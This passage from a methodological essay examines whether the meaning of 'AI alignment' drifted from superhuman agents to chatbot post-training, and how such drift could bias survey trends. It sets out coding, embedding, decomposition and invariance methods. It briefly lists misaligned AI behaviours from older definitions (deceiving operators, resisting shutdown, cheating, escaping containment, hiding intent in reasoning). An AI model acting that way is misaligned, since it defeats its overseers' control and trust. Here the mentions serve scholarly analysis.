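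The computation needed for alignment in this sense can also be measured. Training the largest InstructGPT model with reinforcement learning took 60 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at 10¹⁵ operations per second. Training GPT-3 itself had taken 3,640, so the reinforcement learning added less than 2%. Someone who thought of alignment this way would have some reason to answer "easier", whereas nobody could have estimated what it would take to solve the problem that Soares and Fallenstein described.

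After 2022, it became common to use "alignment" for a part of training. *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023), a literature review, reports that there is no consensus on what AI alignment means and uses "LLM alignment" for the part that concerns language models. *The Superalignment of Superhuman Intelligence with Large Language Models* (2024) lists "alignment training" as the stage after pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) devotes its alignment chapter to instruction fine-tuning and human feedback, but notes that the term is much broader. Textbooks are useful evidence because they show what newcomers learn, though they tend to lag behind research.

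In 2026 the word covers still more. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) observes that current research addresses existing systems, while the debate grew out of concern about hypothetical future ones. LaCroix would rather ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom and with what trade-offs. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reports that people in AI safety apply "the alignment problem" to harms ranging from toxic speech and hallucinations to agents that take unauthorised actions. Unauthorised actions are closer to the worries of 2014 than the problems Ouyang and colleagues set out to fix were, so the meaning of the word may be moving back towards agents.

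| Text | System | Aligned to what | Time horizon | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell, November 2014 | Any sufficiently capable decision-maker | Values of the human race | Future | It pushes things people care about to extremes and seeks resources |
| Soares and Fallenstein, December 2014 | Smarter-than-human agent | Human interests | Future | Catastrophic damage, deception of operators |
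| Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, June 2016 | Robot that helps a person | That person's reward function | Near and distant | It acts on a wrong or poorly learned objective |
| Taylor and colleagues, 2016 | Learning systems far more capable than those of 2016 | Operators' interests | Future | Large side effects, concealed defects |
| Christiano, April 2018 | Powerful AI | What the operator wants | Future | It is trying to do something else |
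| Leike and colleagues, November 2018 | Reinforcement learning agents | User's intentions | Present methods that should scale to superhuman agents | It resists shutdown, cheats or escapes containment |
| Ouyang and colleagues, March 2022 | GPT-3 | Users' intentions, as contractors judge them | Present | Untruthful, toxic or unhelpful text |
| *Foundations of Large Language Models*, January 2025 | Language models | A stand-in for the true goal | Mainly present | Behaviour that departs from the true goal |
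| LaCroix, 2026 | AI systems within institutions | People who delegate to the system or whom it affects | Present | A wrong objective, or people who cannot see what the system is doing |
| Smart and colleagues, 2026 (on others' usage) | Language models and agents | Human values, usually undefined | Mainly present | Toxic speech, hallucinations, unauthorised actions |

The clearest change in meaning falls between the 2018 and 2022 rows. The first ESPAI round took place before this change and the second after it, so the hardness answers rose over the same years. But ten prominent texts only show what the word could mean at each date. Finding out how common each meaning was would require a sample.

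### The case for continuity

Some researchers regard post-training as work on the original alignment problem in newer systems. Ouyang and colleagues write that they chose to improve current systems "instead of focusing abstractly on aligning AI systems that don't yet exist". They concede that this approach leaves out problems that arise only with superhuman systems, but they think it shows researchers which techniques work. They also describe training on human feedback as a building block in several proposals for aligning superhuman AI. Jan Leike, the first author of the 2018 paper, co-led the 2022 team.

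*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) takes a similar position. It argues that for years nobody knew how to study the alignment of superhuman models experimentally, and that progress is now easier. A set of older, undated slides also supports a broad reading. In them, Russell wrote that "we need value alignment even for subintelligent systems in human environments".

Jha and colleagues reject the idea that alignment has a single underlying concept, because a technique that helps with one kind of alignment can set back another. For example, training a model to keep objectionable content out of its written reasoning may improve its reliability as users see it, but may also teach the model to hide its intent. They accept that some techniques could serve more than one concept, such as filtering the training data, which may help with both takeover avoidance and social judiciousness, with little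 loss of the capabilities that matter for task reliability.

When comparing surveys, it matters more whether respondents would rate these problems as equally hard than whether they are one problem. Even if training a chatbot is a first step towards aligning a superintelligence, researchers may find that step easy and the rest very difficult.

The older meaning may also have moved to another word. *The Superalignment of Superhuman Intelligence with Large Language Models* uses "superalignment" for the case where a model is stronger than the human experts who supervise it. The paper defines the task as designing algorithms that learn from imperfectly labelled data, which is somewhat different from the older concern about an agent that seeks resources. Researchers who counted only "alignment" could mistake a change of label for a loss of interest in future systems.

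The main quantitative evidence for continuity comes from *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025), which sorted the content of 172 papers on value alignment published up to November 2023 into six themes, such as the challenges of value alignment, the nature of values, and teamwork between humans and machines. A paper counted towards a theme if at least 10% of its coded passages belonged there. The share of papers on each theme stayed "broadly consistent" from year to year, and thresholds between 5% and 20% gave similar results. McKinlay and colleagues take this as a sign that the themes are lasting challenges for the field.

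However, this is little evidence of what "alignment" referred to. A paper on superintelligent agents and a paper on chatbots can both discuss the challenges of value alignment, so the themes could hold steady even if the kind of system being discussed changed completely. The selection of papers also favours continuity, because McKinlay and colleagues kept papers that both tried to define value alignment and discussed its challenges. That would exclude a typical engineering paper that describes training a chatbot on human feedback and calls the result aligned. One person did all the coding, so there is no way to tell whether someone else would have sorted the passages similarly.

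### How to measure a shift in usage

A more direct study would count the referents of "alignment" instead of themes. Abstracts from the same venues every year would be a good source. For ESPAI, the natural choices are NeurIPS and ICML, since all three rounds surveyed researchers who published there. The investigators should fix their search terms in advance and include "value learning", "AI control" and other names for the problem, to catch work that never used the word "alignment". Because "alignment" has other technical meanings, such as matching words between a sentence and its translation, they should also screen out irrelevant results by the same rules each year. McKinlay and colleagues' database search returned 734 papers, and their first screening left 128.

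The investigators then draw a random sample of abstracts from each year. A sample of 100 per year is enough to detect a large shift, because the margin of error on the difference between two years is at most about 14 percentage points.

Sampling through citations would be a mistake here. Smart and colleagues began with four well-known papers, all on training models with human feedback, and collected papers that cited them. Of the 94 they kept, 82% treated preferences as a stand-in for values. This method is reasonable for examining the assumptions of an influential literature, but citing the result as proof that alignment had come to mean training on human preferences would be circular, because the choice of starting papers made that result likely.

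Two coders should read every sampled abstract independently, recording the system studied, the system the authors worry about, the target and the failure. They need the option to answer "both" or "unclear". Shuffling the years and hiding the dates also helps, because coders, like survey respondents, can shift their standards as they work.

Raw agreement between coders can look impressive when one answer is much more common than the others. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

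$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the proportion of abstracts on which the coders agree, and *p*ₑ is the proportion on which they would agree by chance, given how often each coder uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose each coder labels 90 of 100 abstracts "existing system" and 10 "future system", and they agree on 84 of the existing systems and 4 of the future ones. Then *p*ₒ is 0.88 and *p*ₑ is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, which gives a kappa of only 0.33. The coders share only 4 of the 10 abstracts that each labelled "future system", which are the abstracts that matter for the trend.

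Smart and colleagues' annotators agreed on 86.8% of papers when judging whether a paper identifies whose values it aligns to, but the average kappa was 0.30. When they judged whether a paper treats values as static or dynamic, agreement was 51% and kappa was 0.13. Smart and colleagues describe overall agreement as around 85%, although the fifteen questions in their table average about 70%. They do publish the figures for every question and say that they don't claim to have built an objective survey. A study of trends should also report kappa for each year, since what "alignment" refers to might be easy to identify in papers from 2022 but much harder to identify in papers from 2016.

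The other approach is to use a computer to track which words appear near "alignment". A *word embedding* represents each word as a list of numbers, or vector, so that words that occur in similar contexts have similar vectors. Hamilton, Leskovec and Jurafsky (2016), in *Diachronic Word Embeddings Reveal Statistical Laws of Semantic Change*, checked several kinds of embedding against known historical changes of meaning, then applied them to texts in four languages spanning two centuries.

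The usual procedure is to train a separate embedding on each period. The resulting vectors aren't directly comparable, because each training run can place the whole vocabulary at a different rotation. *Diachronic word embeddings and semantic shifts* (2018), a survey of this research, describes two remedies. One, known as Procrustes alignment (yet another meaning of the word), finds the rotation that brings the two vocabularies as close together as possible:

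$$R = \arg\min_{Q^{\top}Q = I} \lVert W_1 Q - W_2 \rVert_F$$

*W*₁ and *W*₂ hold the vectors from the two periods, one row per word, and *Q* ranges over rotations and reflections. After applying *R*, the investigator measures how far the earlier vector for "alignment" is from the later one.

The other remedy avoids rotation by comparing the word's similarities to a fixed set of other words at each date. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the similarity of "alignment" to "superintelligence", "agent", "fine-tuning" and "preference" was 0.6, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2 in 2016, and 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.6 in 2022. The cosine between these two lists is 0.64, and it would be 1 if the pattern had stayed the same. An advantage of this remedy is that it shows which neighbours changed.

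Hamilton and colleagues also proposed, as general laws, that rarer words change meaning faster and that words with more meanings change faster regardless of their frequency. Both laws would suggest that "alignment" was likely to shift. But *Diachronic word embeddings and semantic shifts* reports that later research questioned some of the proposed laws, so looking at the abstracts is still necessary.

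Embeddings can show a change in meaning that didn't happen. A standard embedding gives each word one vector, so a boom in papers on aligning images with text would move the vector for "alignment" even if nobody changed what they meant by AI alignment. Treating "AI alignment" and "value alignment" as single words reduces this problem. Researchers have used the same methods to find differences between genres and between political actors, so a change in the mix of venues could look like a change over time. A few years of abstracts is also a small corpus, so some of the movement may be noise. To estimate how much, the investigator can split one year's abstracts at random, train an embedding on each half and measure how far the vector for "alignment" moves between them.

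Even a reliable shift in the embedding of "alignment" needs interpretation. "Reward" and "feedback" are close neighbours of the word both in Leike and colleagues' plans for superhuman agents and in Ouyang and colleagues' work on GPT-3, so these neighbours don't show which kind of system is meant. Embeddings can cover every abstract and suggest when usage changed, but somebody still has to read a sample to find out what "alignment" referred to.

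### From papers to respondents

The meaning of "alignment" in papers can change without changing how survey respondents read an item. ESPAI invites people who publish on any topic at its venues, and most of them may never have written about alignment. They may have picked up the word from colleagues or the news, or hardly know it. Russell's passage could also keep what respondents take the word to refer to the same while usage in the literature changed.

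Respondents' understanding of alignment could also change without a change in the papers they read. Someone who has spent a year using chatbots might picture one when reading the passage, even if they have never read a paper that defines alignment differently. Restricting the corpus to papers by people the survey invited would narrow the gap between papers and respondents, but people don't necessarily answer a questionnaire with the definition they would use in an abstract. A corpus study can suggest which readings to look for and in which years, but someone has to ask respondents to learn which ones they had in mind.

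## How a shift in meaning can create or hide a trend

When respondents have different kinds of system in mind, they are in effect answering different questions, and a survey's average combines their answers. The average can then change because the share of respondents thinking of each kind of system changes, even if nobody would answer any one of those questions differently. A small model shows how large this effect can be.

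### Two readings of one question

Suppose that a share *s* of respondents picture post-trained language models and rate the difficulty of aligning them at *m*₁ on average. The rest picture superhuman agents and rate the difficulty at *m*₂. If "much easier" counts as 1, "as hard as other problems" as 3 and "much harder" as 5, the survey's mean is

$$M = s\,m_1 + (1-s)\,m_2$$

Here are three survey rounds with invented numbers:

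| Round | Share picturing language models (*s*) | Their rating (*m*₁) | Rating by those picturing agents (*m*₂) | Survey mean (*M*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 2.5 | 4.2 | 4.03 |
| B | 0.7 | 2.5 | 4.2 | 3.01 |
| C | 0.4 | 2.0 | 3.7 | 3.02 |

Between rounds A and B, nobody changes their judgement of either problem, but many more people picture language models, and that alone lowers the mean by a full step on the scale. Between B and C, both ratings fall by half a step because respondents have come to think that alignment is easier. But fewer of them picture language models, perhaps because agents are in the news again, so the mean hardly moves. Someone who saw only the last column would wrongly conclude that opinion changed between A and B and stayed about the same between B and C.

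The example works only if people rate language models as easier to align than superhuman agents, as at least some researchers would. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* argues that overseeing systems less smart than humans "should not be that hard", because a person can read a transcript, see whether something is wrong and fix it. Nobody can reliably do this when the system is smarter than its overseer. It is unknown how many survey respondents share this view, or how much harder they would rate one problem than the other.

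### Splitting a change into judgements and readings

The sociologist Evelyn Kitagawa published a method for this kind of problem in 1955. Demographers wanted to know how much of the difference between two populations' death rates came from their age structures, and how much from different death rates at the same age. In the survey case, the two readings of the question take the place of age groups. *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* (Oaxaca and Sierminska, 2025) gives the formula for percentages, but the same algebra works for average ratings.

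Write Δ for the change between two rounds and a bar for the average of the two rounds. The change in a product is then exactly

$$\Delta(s\,m_1) = \bar{s}\,\Delta m_1 + \bar{m}_1\,\Delta s$$

Doing the same for (1 − *s*)*m*₂ and adding the results gives

$$\Delta M = \underbrace{\bar{s}\,\Delta m_1 + (1-\bar{s})\,\Delta m_2}_{\text{changed judgements}} \;+\; \underbrace{(\bar{m}_1-\bar{m}_2)\,\Delta s}_{\text{changed readings}}$$

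From A to B, the judgement part is zero and the reading part is −1.7 × 0.6 = −1.02, which accounts for the whole fall. From B to C, the judgement part is −0.5 and the reading part is −1.7 × −0.3 = +0.51, so they almost cancel out.

The split depends on the choice of weights when ratings and shares change together. Suppose *s* rises from 0.1 to 0.7 as before, *m*₂ stays at 4.2, and *m*₁ falls from 2.5 to 1.5. The mean falls by 1.72. With averaged weights, changed judgements account for 0.40 of this and changed readings for 1.32. With the first round's values as weights, they account for 0.10 and 1.02, and 0.60 is left over because the group that lowered its rating also grew. Kitagawa's three-part version reports this leftover separately, which is more informative when the leftover is large.

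For a survey reported in percentages, *m*₁ and *m*₂ in the formula become the share of each group that answered "harder" or "much harder". Oaxaca and Sierminska point out that the method needs only these group figures, not individual records. A survey team could therefore publish a small table for each round and let others do the calculation without exposing anyone's answers.

Someone has to find out which system each respondent had in mind. Otherwise, an analyst can only estimate how much interpretations of the question would have had to shift to produce the trend. If the ratings for the two systems differ by 1.7, the share of respondents picturing language models would have to fall by about 29 percentage points for changed interpretations alone to raise the mean by 0.5. If a fall that large seems implausible, changed interpretations are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

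The judgement part can also be misleading if the people who switch readings differ from those who don't. Suppose half of those picturing agents rate the difficulty at 5 and half at 3.4, which gives the average of 4.2. If the less worried half all start to picture language models instead, *m*₂ rises to 5. The formula would count this as a change in judgement, although nobody has changed their mind about agents. Asking every respondent to rate both kinds of system would avoid the problem.

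A changed reading of the question can also reflect a real change of opinion. The essay *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* argues that some earlier concerns don't apply to language models, and explains that its author has become less worried mainly because of what these models are like and the progress in aligning them. Someone who now expects advanced AI to grow out of language models has a reason to picture them when answering. Whether to treat this as bias depends on what the survey is meant to measure. If it is meant to measure the difficulty of aligning whatever powerful systems people end up building, this respondent has learned something relevant.

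As long as people rate language models as easier to align than other systems, the trend in rated difficulty is biased downwards when a growing share of respondents picture language models, and upwards when that share shrinks. The clearest sign of this is a mean that moves overall but stays flat within each reading of the question. Published percentages can also offer a hint, because answers vary more when respondents are split between readings. In the example, the gap between the two readings contributes 0.26 to the variance of the answers in round A and 0.61 in round B. Real disagreement about a single problem would also increase the variance, so a high variance can only suggest that respondents read the question differently.

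### When the other problems get easier

The ESPAI hardness item measures the difficulty of alignment relative to other problems, so respondents will tend to move towards "harder" if the other problems become easier while alignment stays the same. Easier comparison problems can also hide progress on alignment. Suppose a respondent rates the difficulty of alignment at 6 out of 10 in one year and 4 in a later one, and gives the other problems he thinks of the same average ratings. He answers "as hard as other problems" both times, so his answers don't show the progress.

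People may judge something by its place among the values they have encountered, rather than by comparing it with an average. Albrecht and Spektor's *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* describes one account of this, the psychologist Allen Parducci's range–frequency theory. According to the theory, a judgement depends partly on where something lies between the lowest and highest of those values, and partly on its rank among all of them.

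Suppose five problems have difficulties of 2, 5, 6, 8 and 10, and alignment's difficulty is 6. Alignment is halfway between the extremes and third in rank, so it scores 0.5 for both position and rank. If the 5 falls to 3 and the 8 to 4, alignment is still halfway between 2 and 10, but it is now the second hardest of the five, so its rank score rises to 0.75. With equal weights, its overall score rises from 0.5 to 0.625, and alignment looks harder even though its difficulty is still 6.

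If the hardest problem also becomes much harder, moving from 10 to 18, alignment is only a quarter of the way up the range, and its overall score returns to 0.5. Drift in the comparison class can therefore come from a change in one extreme example as well as in the typical problem.

The bias will usually be upwards when AI is advancing quickly. But it could disappear or reverse if respondents stop thinking of solved problems as "problems in AI" and compare alignment only with unsolved ones. For example, a researcher may have counted speech recognition as a problem in AI in 2016 but not in 2023.

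One way to detect this drift is to ask for a rating that doesn't depend on other current research. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* measures difficulty in person-years of effort, and ranks AI safety as harder than developing steam engines but probably less hard than the Apollo programme. The effort those past projects took won't change. If ratings against a fixed standard stay level while the ESPAI-style rating rises, the comparison class has probably changed. Another sign would be a similar rise in the relative ratings of unrelated problems on which researchers have made little progress.

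### When solved parts stop counting

People may also stop using the word "alignment" for the parts of the problem that researchers have solved. The word would then cover only the unsolved parts, so alignment would tend to look hard however much progress researchers had made.

Suppose "alignment" covers ten problems with difficulties from 1 to 10, which average 5.5. Researchers solve the three easiest. If respondents include the solved problems and count their remaining difficulty as zero, the average falls to 4.9. If respondents leave out the solved problems, the average of the other seven is 7. So the same progress can lower the rating by 0.6 or raise it by 1.5, depending only on what people include. A well-known precedent is the "AI effect", in which people stop regarding a task such as playing chess as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it.

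It can be difficult to tell whether someone has changed what they count as the hard part of alignment. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* discusses a dispute over whether Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger, all at MIRI, should conclude that value alignment is easier than they had thought, because GPT-4 seems to follow directions and respect moral constraints fairly well. The essay opens by denying that it accuses MIRI of having thought AIs wouldn't understand human values. The dispute therefore depends largely on what each side originally considered the hard part.

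A researcher who always thought the hard part was making a superhuman system act on human values, rather than understand them, can reasonably say that GPT-4 changes little. Another might have named understanding as a central difficulty in 2016 and left it out in 2023. Both could tick "much harder" in 2023, but only the second would have stopped counting a part of the problem that had been solved. Telling them apart requires knowing what each thought the problem consisted of before the progress happened.

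This shrinking-remainder effect biases ratings upwards and hides progress. It would show up if researchers rated a fixed list of subproblems in each round and most of those ratings fell while the rating for "alignment" as a whole stayed high. Another check is to ask how much of the work is done, because the total then has to include the solved parts. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* guesses that 10% to 20% of the work is done.

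The bias is in the opposite direction if "alignment" stops covering the hard part of the problem. A respondent who uses "superalignment" for anything involving superhuman systems may take "alignment" to mean the more manageable work on current models, and so rate it as less difficult.

### When "much harder" means something else

Recalibration can also change the share of respondents who answer "much harder". Suppose ten people judge the difficulty of alignment at 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10, and each ticks "much harder" for anything at 9 or above. Two of them tick it. If all ten lower the cut-off to 8, a third person ticks it too, and the share rises from 20% to 30% without any change in judgement. If they raise the cut-off instead, the share falls.

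When only the top cut-off moves, people switch between "harder" and "much harder", and the total for the two stays the same. The ESPAI answers changed this way between 2022 and 2023, but they would also have done so if the most worried respondents had become slightly less worried. A better test is to have people rate a fixed description of some other problem in every round. If they call that problem "much harder" more often too, and have no reason to think it has changed, they are probably using the scale differently.

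### When people start to notice smaller failures

A cut-off can move because of what people have recently seen. *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) reports seven experiments on whether people widen a category when clear examples of it become rare. In the first, 21 Harvard students saw 1,000 dots one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and judged whether each was blue. For one group, half the dots came from the blue end of the range throughout. For the other, that share was 50% for the first 200 dots, then fell in steps to 6% by dot 351 and stayed there.

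The students who saw a constant mix judged the same colours the same way at the beginning and the end. Those who saw fewer and fewer blue dots began to call some dots blue that they would have rejected earlier.

This happened even when people were warned that blue dots would become rarer, and even when the drop was sudden. In another experiment, with 91 students, some were told to answer consistently, and others were told the same and also had the chance of a $10 bonus. The effect was smaller with the bonus than in the ordinary version (15.3 against 22.0 in the statistical model) but, oddly, larger with the instruction alone (27.8). When blue dots became more common, the effect reversed and students called fewer dots blue.

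Two further experiments used judgements less like seeing colours. In one, 48 students decided whether computer-generated faces were threatening. In the other, 84 students acted as an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 research proposals. Some proposals were harmless, some clearly unethical and some ambiguous, such as giving people a plant as a remedy for itching when it causes itching. When the share of unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4% for one group, those students began to reject more of the ambiguous ones.

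The same may happen to researchers who judge the behaviour of AI systems. As flagrant failures become rare, they may start to count milder ones as misalignment and conclude that the problem is as bad as ever. The bias would again be upwards. Survey designers could detect it by showing respondents the same set of model transcripts in every round and asking which ones contain a failure of alignment. If respondents flag more of the borderline transcripts in later rounds, they are using a broader definition of misalignment.

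There is historical evidence of similar widening outside the laboratory. The psychologist Nick Haslam introduced the term "concept creep" in 2016 for the gradual expansion of harm-related concepts. *Concept Creep and Psychiatrization* gives the example of bullying, which in the 1970s meant intentional, repeated aggression by a child against a less powerful child. The word later came to include the behaviour of adults at work and exclusion from a group, which Haslam called horizontal creep because these are different kinds of behaviour. It also came to include unrepeated or unintentional acts, which he called vertical creep because they are less extreme.

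According to *Do Concepts Creep to the Left and the Right?*, Haslam thought an explanation must account for why only negative concepts expand this way. Unlike "alignment", "misalignment" is a negative concept. In 2014 "misalignment" meant catastrophic behaviour by a superhuman agent, and by 2022 it could also mean untruthful text from a language model. This looks like both kinds of creep, although Jha and colleagues treat the two meanings as separate concepts that share a name.

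The effect of such creep on difficulty ratings is hard to predict. Milder examples should make the problem seem easier to respondents who think of a typical failure, but a longer list should make it seem harder to those who think about eliminating every failure.

Concepts don't always creep in the expected direction. In *Have the concepts of 'anxiety' and 'depression' been normalized or pathologized?*, Xiao, Baes and colleagues (2023) studied more than 133 million words of psychology abstracts and more than 500 million words of general American text from 1970 to 2018. They scored the words within five places of "anxiety" or "depression" by how unpleasant and intense people find them. Earlier research with this method had found that "trauma" came to appear near milder words in psychology abstracts. Xiao and colleagues expected the same, but the words around both terms became more severe in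 both collections, partly because "disorder" and "symptom" became more common near "anxiety". We therefore can't assume, without checking, that the concept of misalignment has widened.

### How far the laboratory results apply to experts

Later experiments have found Levari and colleagues' effect, but less consistently than the original seven did. In *‘Concept creep’ in perceptions of mental illness* (Speerforck, Jürgensen and colleagues, 2024), 138 students judged whether 240 short descriptions of people indicated mental illness. As clear cases became rarer, the students applied the label more readily. The effect was small (*p* = 0.02), and the study had only about a 65% chance of detecting an effect of that size.

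Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) found in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* that the direction of the shift depends on whether people are told if they were right. They analysed 51 online participants who judged coloured dots both with and without feedback, while the share of blue dots fell from 50% to 10%. Participants called more dots blue without feedback, as in the original experiments, and fewer with it. In both cases, they could tell the colours apart about as well as before, and only their cut-off moved, as in the "much harder" example.

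Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice they are saying "blue" less often and compensate, whereas people with feedback notice that most of their mistakes are false alarms and become more cautious. Alignment researchers get some feedback on individual failures, for instance when a colleague shows that a suspicious output had an innocent cause. But they have no correct answer to check against when they judge whether alignment is "harder" than other problems, so it isn't clear which group they resemble more.

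The best evidence about experts comes from medicine. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe, 2025) compared 25 novices with 21 medical professionals, mostly laboratory technologists. Both groups looked for blast cells, abnormal white blood cells that are often a sign of leukaemia, while the share of these cells fell from 50% to 20%. With feedback, both groups became more cautious about calling a cell a blast, though the professionals changed less than the novices. Without feedback, neither group's threshold changed significantly. The groups were small and the fall was less steep than in Levari and colleagues' experiments, so the study could have missed a modest effect.

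Albrecht and Spektor doubt that the effect is universal. They cite research in which it appeared in judgements of women's body size but not men's, which is hard to explain if people respond only to how often they see something. They also report that Levari weakened or removed the effect in 2022 by widening the range of the category that was becoming rare. This fits range–frequency theory and resembles the example in which a much harder problem brought alignment's score back down. If flagrant AI failures became rarer but the worst of them became more serious, researchers might not widen the category at all.

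Unlike people judging dots, ESPAI respondents rate one problem once, and most of those in a later round did not answer the earlier one. The laboratory effect builds up over hundreds of quick judgements in a single session, and none of these experiments tested whether it lasts for years. Participants also judged whether something belonged to a category, not how hard it would be to eliminate.

It is also uncertain whether researchers see fewer alignment failures than they used to. Even if a model fails less often per conversation, the number of failures that reach the news can rise if far more people use it. Levari and colleagues' reversed experiment would then be more relevant, and researchers might start to overlook behaviour that would once have worried them.

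## How to test for invariance when several questions were asked

A change of opinion about alignment should affect a respondent's answers to every question on the subject, but a change in how people read one question should mainly affect answers to that question. Asking several questions about the same judgement can therefore reveal some changes in interpretation that can't be detected with a single question. Analysts usually look for these changes with a *factor model*, which treats the answers to all the questions as signs of one latent variable.

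### A model for ordered answers

Suppose that before ticking a box, each respondent leans more or less strongly towards the "harder" end of the scale. Call the strength of this leaning *y*\*. It is continuous, and it depends on the respondent's judgement *h*:

$$y^* = a + b\,h + e$$

The *intercept* *a* is the average leaning of people whose *h* is zero. The *loading* *b* is how much the leaning rises when *h* rises by one unit, so a question with a loading near zero is almost useless for measuring *h*. The error *e* is everything else that affects the answer, such as a misreading or an opinion that concerns only this question.

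Four *thresholds*, *τ*₁ to *τ*₄, divide the leaning into five ranges, one for each answer option. Someone whose leaning is below *τ*₁ ticks "much easier", someone between *τ*₁ and *τ*₂ ticks "easier", and so on up to "much harder" above *τ*₄. In this model, recalibration is a change in the thresholds. For example, *τ*₃ falls if people start to use "harder" more freely.

Tse, Lai and Zhang (2023), in *Does strict invariance matter?*, use this model for questionnaires in general. They note that analysts usually set the intercept *a* to zero and estimate the thresholds, because raising *a* by half a unit has the same effect as lowering all four thresholds by half a unit.

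### Why one question is not enough

Let *μ* be the average of *h* in a given year and *σ* the standard deviation of the leaning. If *h* and the error both follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, the share of respondents above threshold *c* is

$$P(y^* > \tau_c) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{a + b\mu - \tau_c}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ gives the proportion of a standard normal distribution that lies below a value. Suppose that opinion changes and *μ* rises by *δ*. The numerator becomes *a* + *bμ* + *bδ* − *τ*_c. Now suppose instead that opinion stays the same and every threshold falls by *bδ*. The numerator becomes *a* + *bμ* − (*τ*_c − *bδ*), which is the same number. This holds at all four thresholds, so the two explanations predict identical percentages for every option, and a larger sample would not help to separate them.

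If the leanings behind the 2016 ESPAI hardness answers follow a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the published percentages put the thresholds at about −1.48, −0.65, 0.45 and 1.29. Raising the average by 0.5 predicts that 2% will answer "much easier", 10% "easier", 35% "as hard", 31% "harder" and 22% "much harder". The 2023 figures were 3%, 10%, 30%, 36% and 21%. The trend could therefore reflect a rise of about half a standard deviation in judged difficulty, but lowering all the thresholds by 0.5 predicts exactly the same percentages. The five-point gaps for "as hard" and "harder" might mean that the thresholds moved unevenly, or only that researchers' judgements don't follow a normal distribution.

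With several questions, a rise of *δ* in the average of *h* should raise the average leaning on each question by that question's loading times *δ*. Suppose three questions have equal loadings, and the average leanings rise by 0.5, 0.5 and 0. No single change in the average of *h* can explain all three results, so at least one question must work differently than before.

However, if *every* question's thresholds fall in proportion to its loading, the result looks exactly like a rise in *h*, by the same algebra as before. Invariance tests therefore detect drift only when the questions drift apart from one another. This is a serious limitation for surveys about alignment, because a respondent who now pictures a chatbot instead of a superhuman agent will probably do so for every question in the block.

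### The levels of invariance

An analyst fits the model to all the survey rounds at once, then requires more and more of its parameters to be the same in every round. If a new requirement makes the model fit noticeably worse, the analyst rejects that level of invariance. *Measurement invariance in the social sciences* (Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues, 2022) reviews the procedure and the comparisons each level permits.

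| Level | What has to be the same in every round | What the analyst may then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which questions reflect which latent variable | Nothing yet |
| Metric | The loadings as well | How *h* relates to other things, such as experience |
| Scalar | The intercepts or thresholds as well | The average of *h* |
| Strict | The error variances as well | For ordered answers, raw averages too |

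Metric invariance isn't enough for comparing averages between years. Suppose everyone answers a question half a step higher in 2023 than people with the same judgement did in 2016. The measured gap between junior and senior researchers in 2023 is still correct, because the extra half step raises both groups' averages equally. But the measured rise since 2016 is half a step too large.

With ordered answers, the tests can be run in more than one sequence. One common sequence tests the loadings first, as with continuous answers, and then the thresholds. Another tests the thresholds first, as *Assessing evidence of measurement invariance of the Mental Health Inventory (MHI-5)* did when it compared men's and women's answers to a short questionnaire. Testing the thresholds first makes sense because a loading is the number of units of leaning per unit of *h*, and the leaning is unobserved, so the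 thresholds have to set its units. If a question has only two options, loadings and thresholds have to be tested together.

Ordered answers also make strict invariance more important. For continuous answers, unequal error variances don't bias a comparison of averages, and many analysts skip the last step. But Tse and colleagues explain that with ordered answers, more error can change the proportion of people in each category even if the thresholds and the average of *h* stay the same. In the ESPAI example, suppose researchers come to read the hardness question in more varied ways, and the standard deviation of the leaning grows from 1 to 1.3. The share answering "much harder" rises from 10% to 16%, and the share answering "harder" or "much harder" rises from 33% to 37%, although the average judgement hasn't changed.

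Tse and colleagues simulated 2,500 data sets for each of many conditions to see how often this misleads people. In the worst condition, two groups of 500 had the same average *h*, but three questions had 2.25 times as much error variance in one group as in the other. A standard test on the raw averages falsely found a difference in up to 19.5% of the data sets, instead of the intended 5%. Comparing the estimated averages of *h* avoids the problem if the questions have at least three options and the analyst has the right thresholds. With only two options, that comparison also requires equal error variances. An analyst testing ESPAI answers should therefore keep all five options rather than first reducing them to "harder" and "not harder".

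### How much worse is too much?

Statisticians use a chi-square statistic, χ², to measure how far a model is from the data. They compare it with the model's degrees of freedom (*df*), the number of independent ways the data could have differed from the model. If the model is correct, χ² should be roughly equal to *df*. To test for invariance, one can require the loadings or thresholds to be equal and check whether χ² rises by more than chance would allow. In a large sample, though, this test rejects invariance over differences too small to matter.

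Most analysts therefore look at two other indices. The *comparative fit index* (CFI) compares the model, M, with a baseline model, 0, in which the questions have nothing to do with one another:

$$\text{CFI} = 1 - \frac{\chi^2_M - df_M}{\chi^2_0 - df_0}$$

A CFI of 0.95 means that the model removes 95% of the baseline's excess misfit. The *root mean square error of approximation* (RMSEA) spreads the excess misfit over the degrees of freedom and the sample of *N* people:

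$$\text{RMSEA} = \sqrt{\frac{\chi^2_M - df_M}{df_M\,(N-1)}}$$

A lower RMSEA means a better fit. In both formulas, a negative excess counts as zero. With several groups, software often multiplies the RMSEA by the square root of the number of groups.

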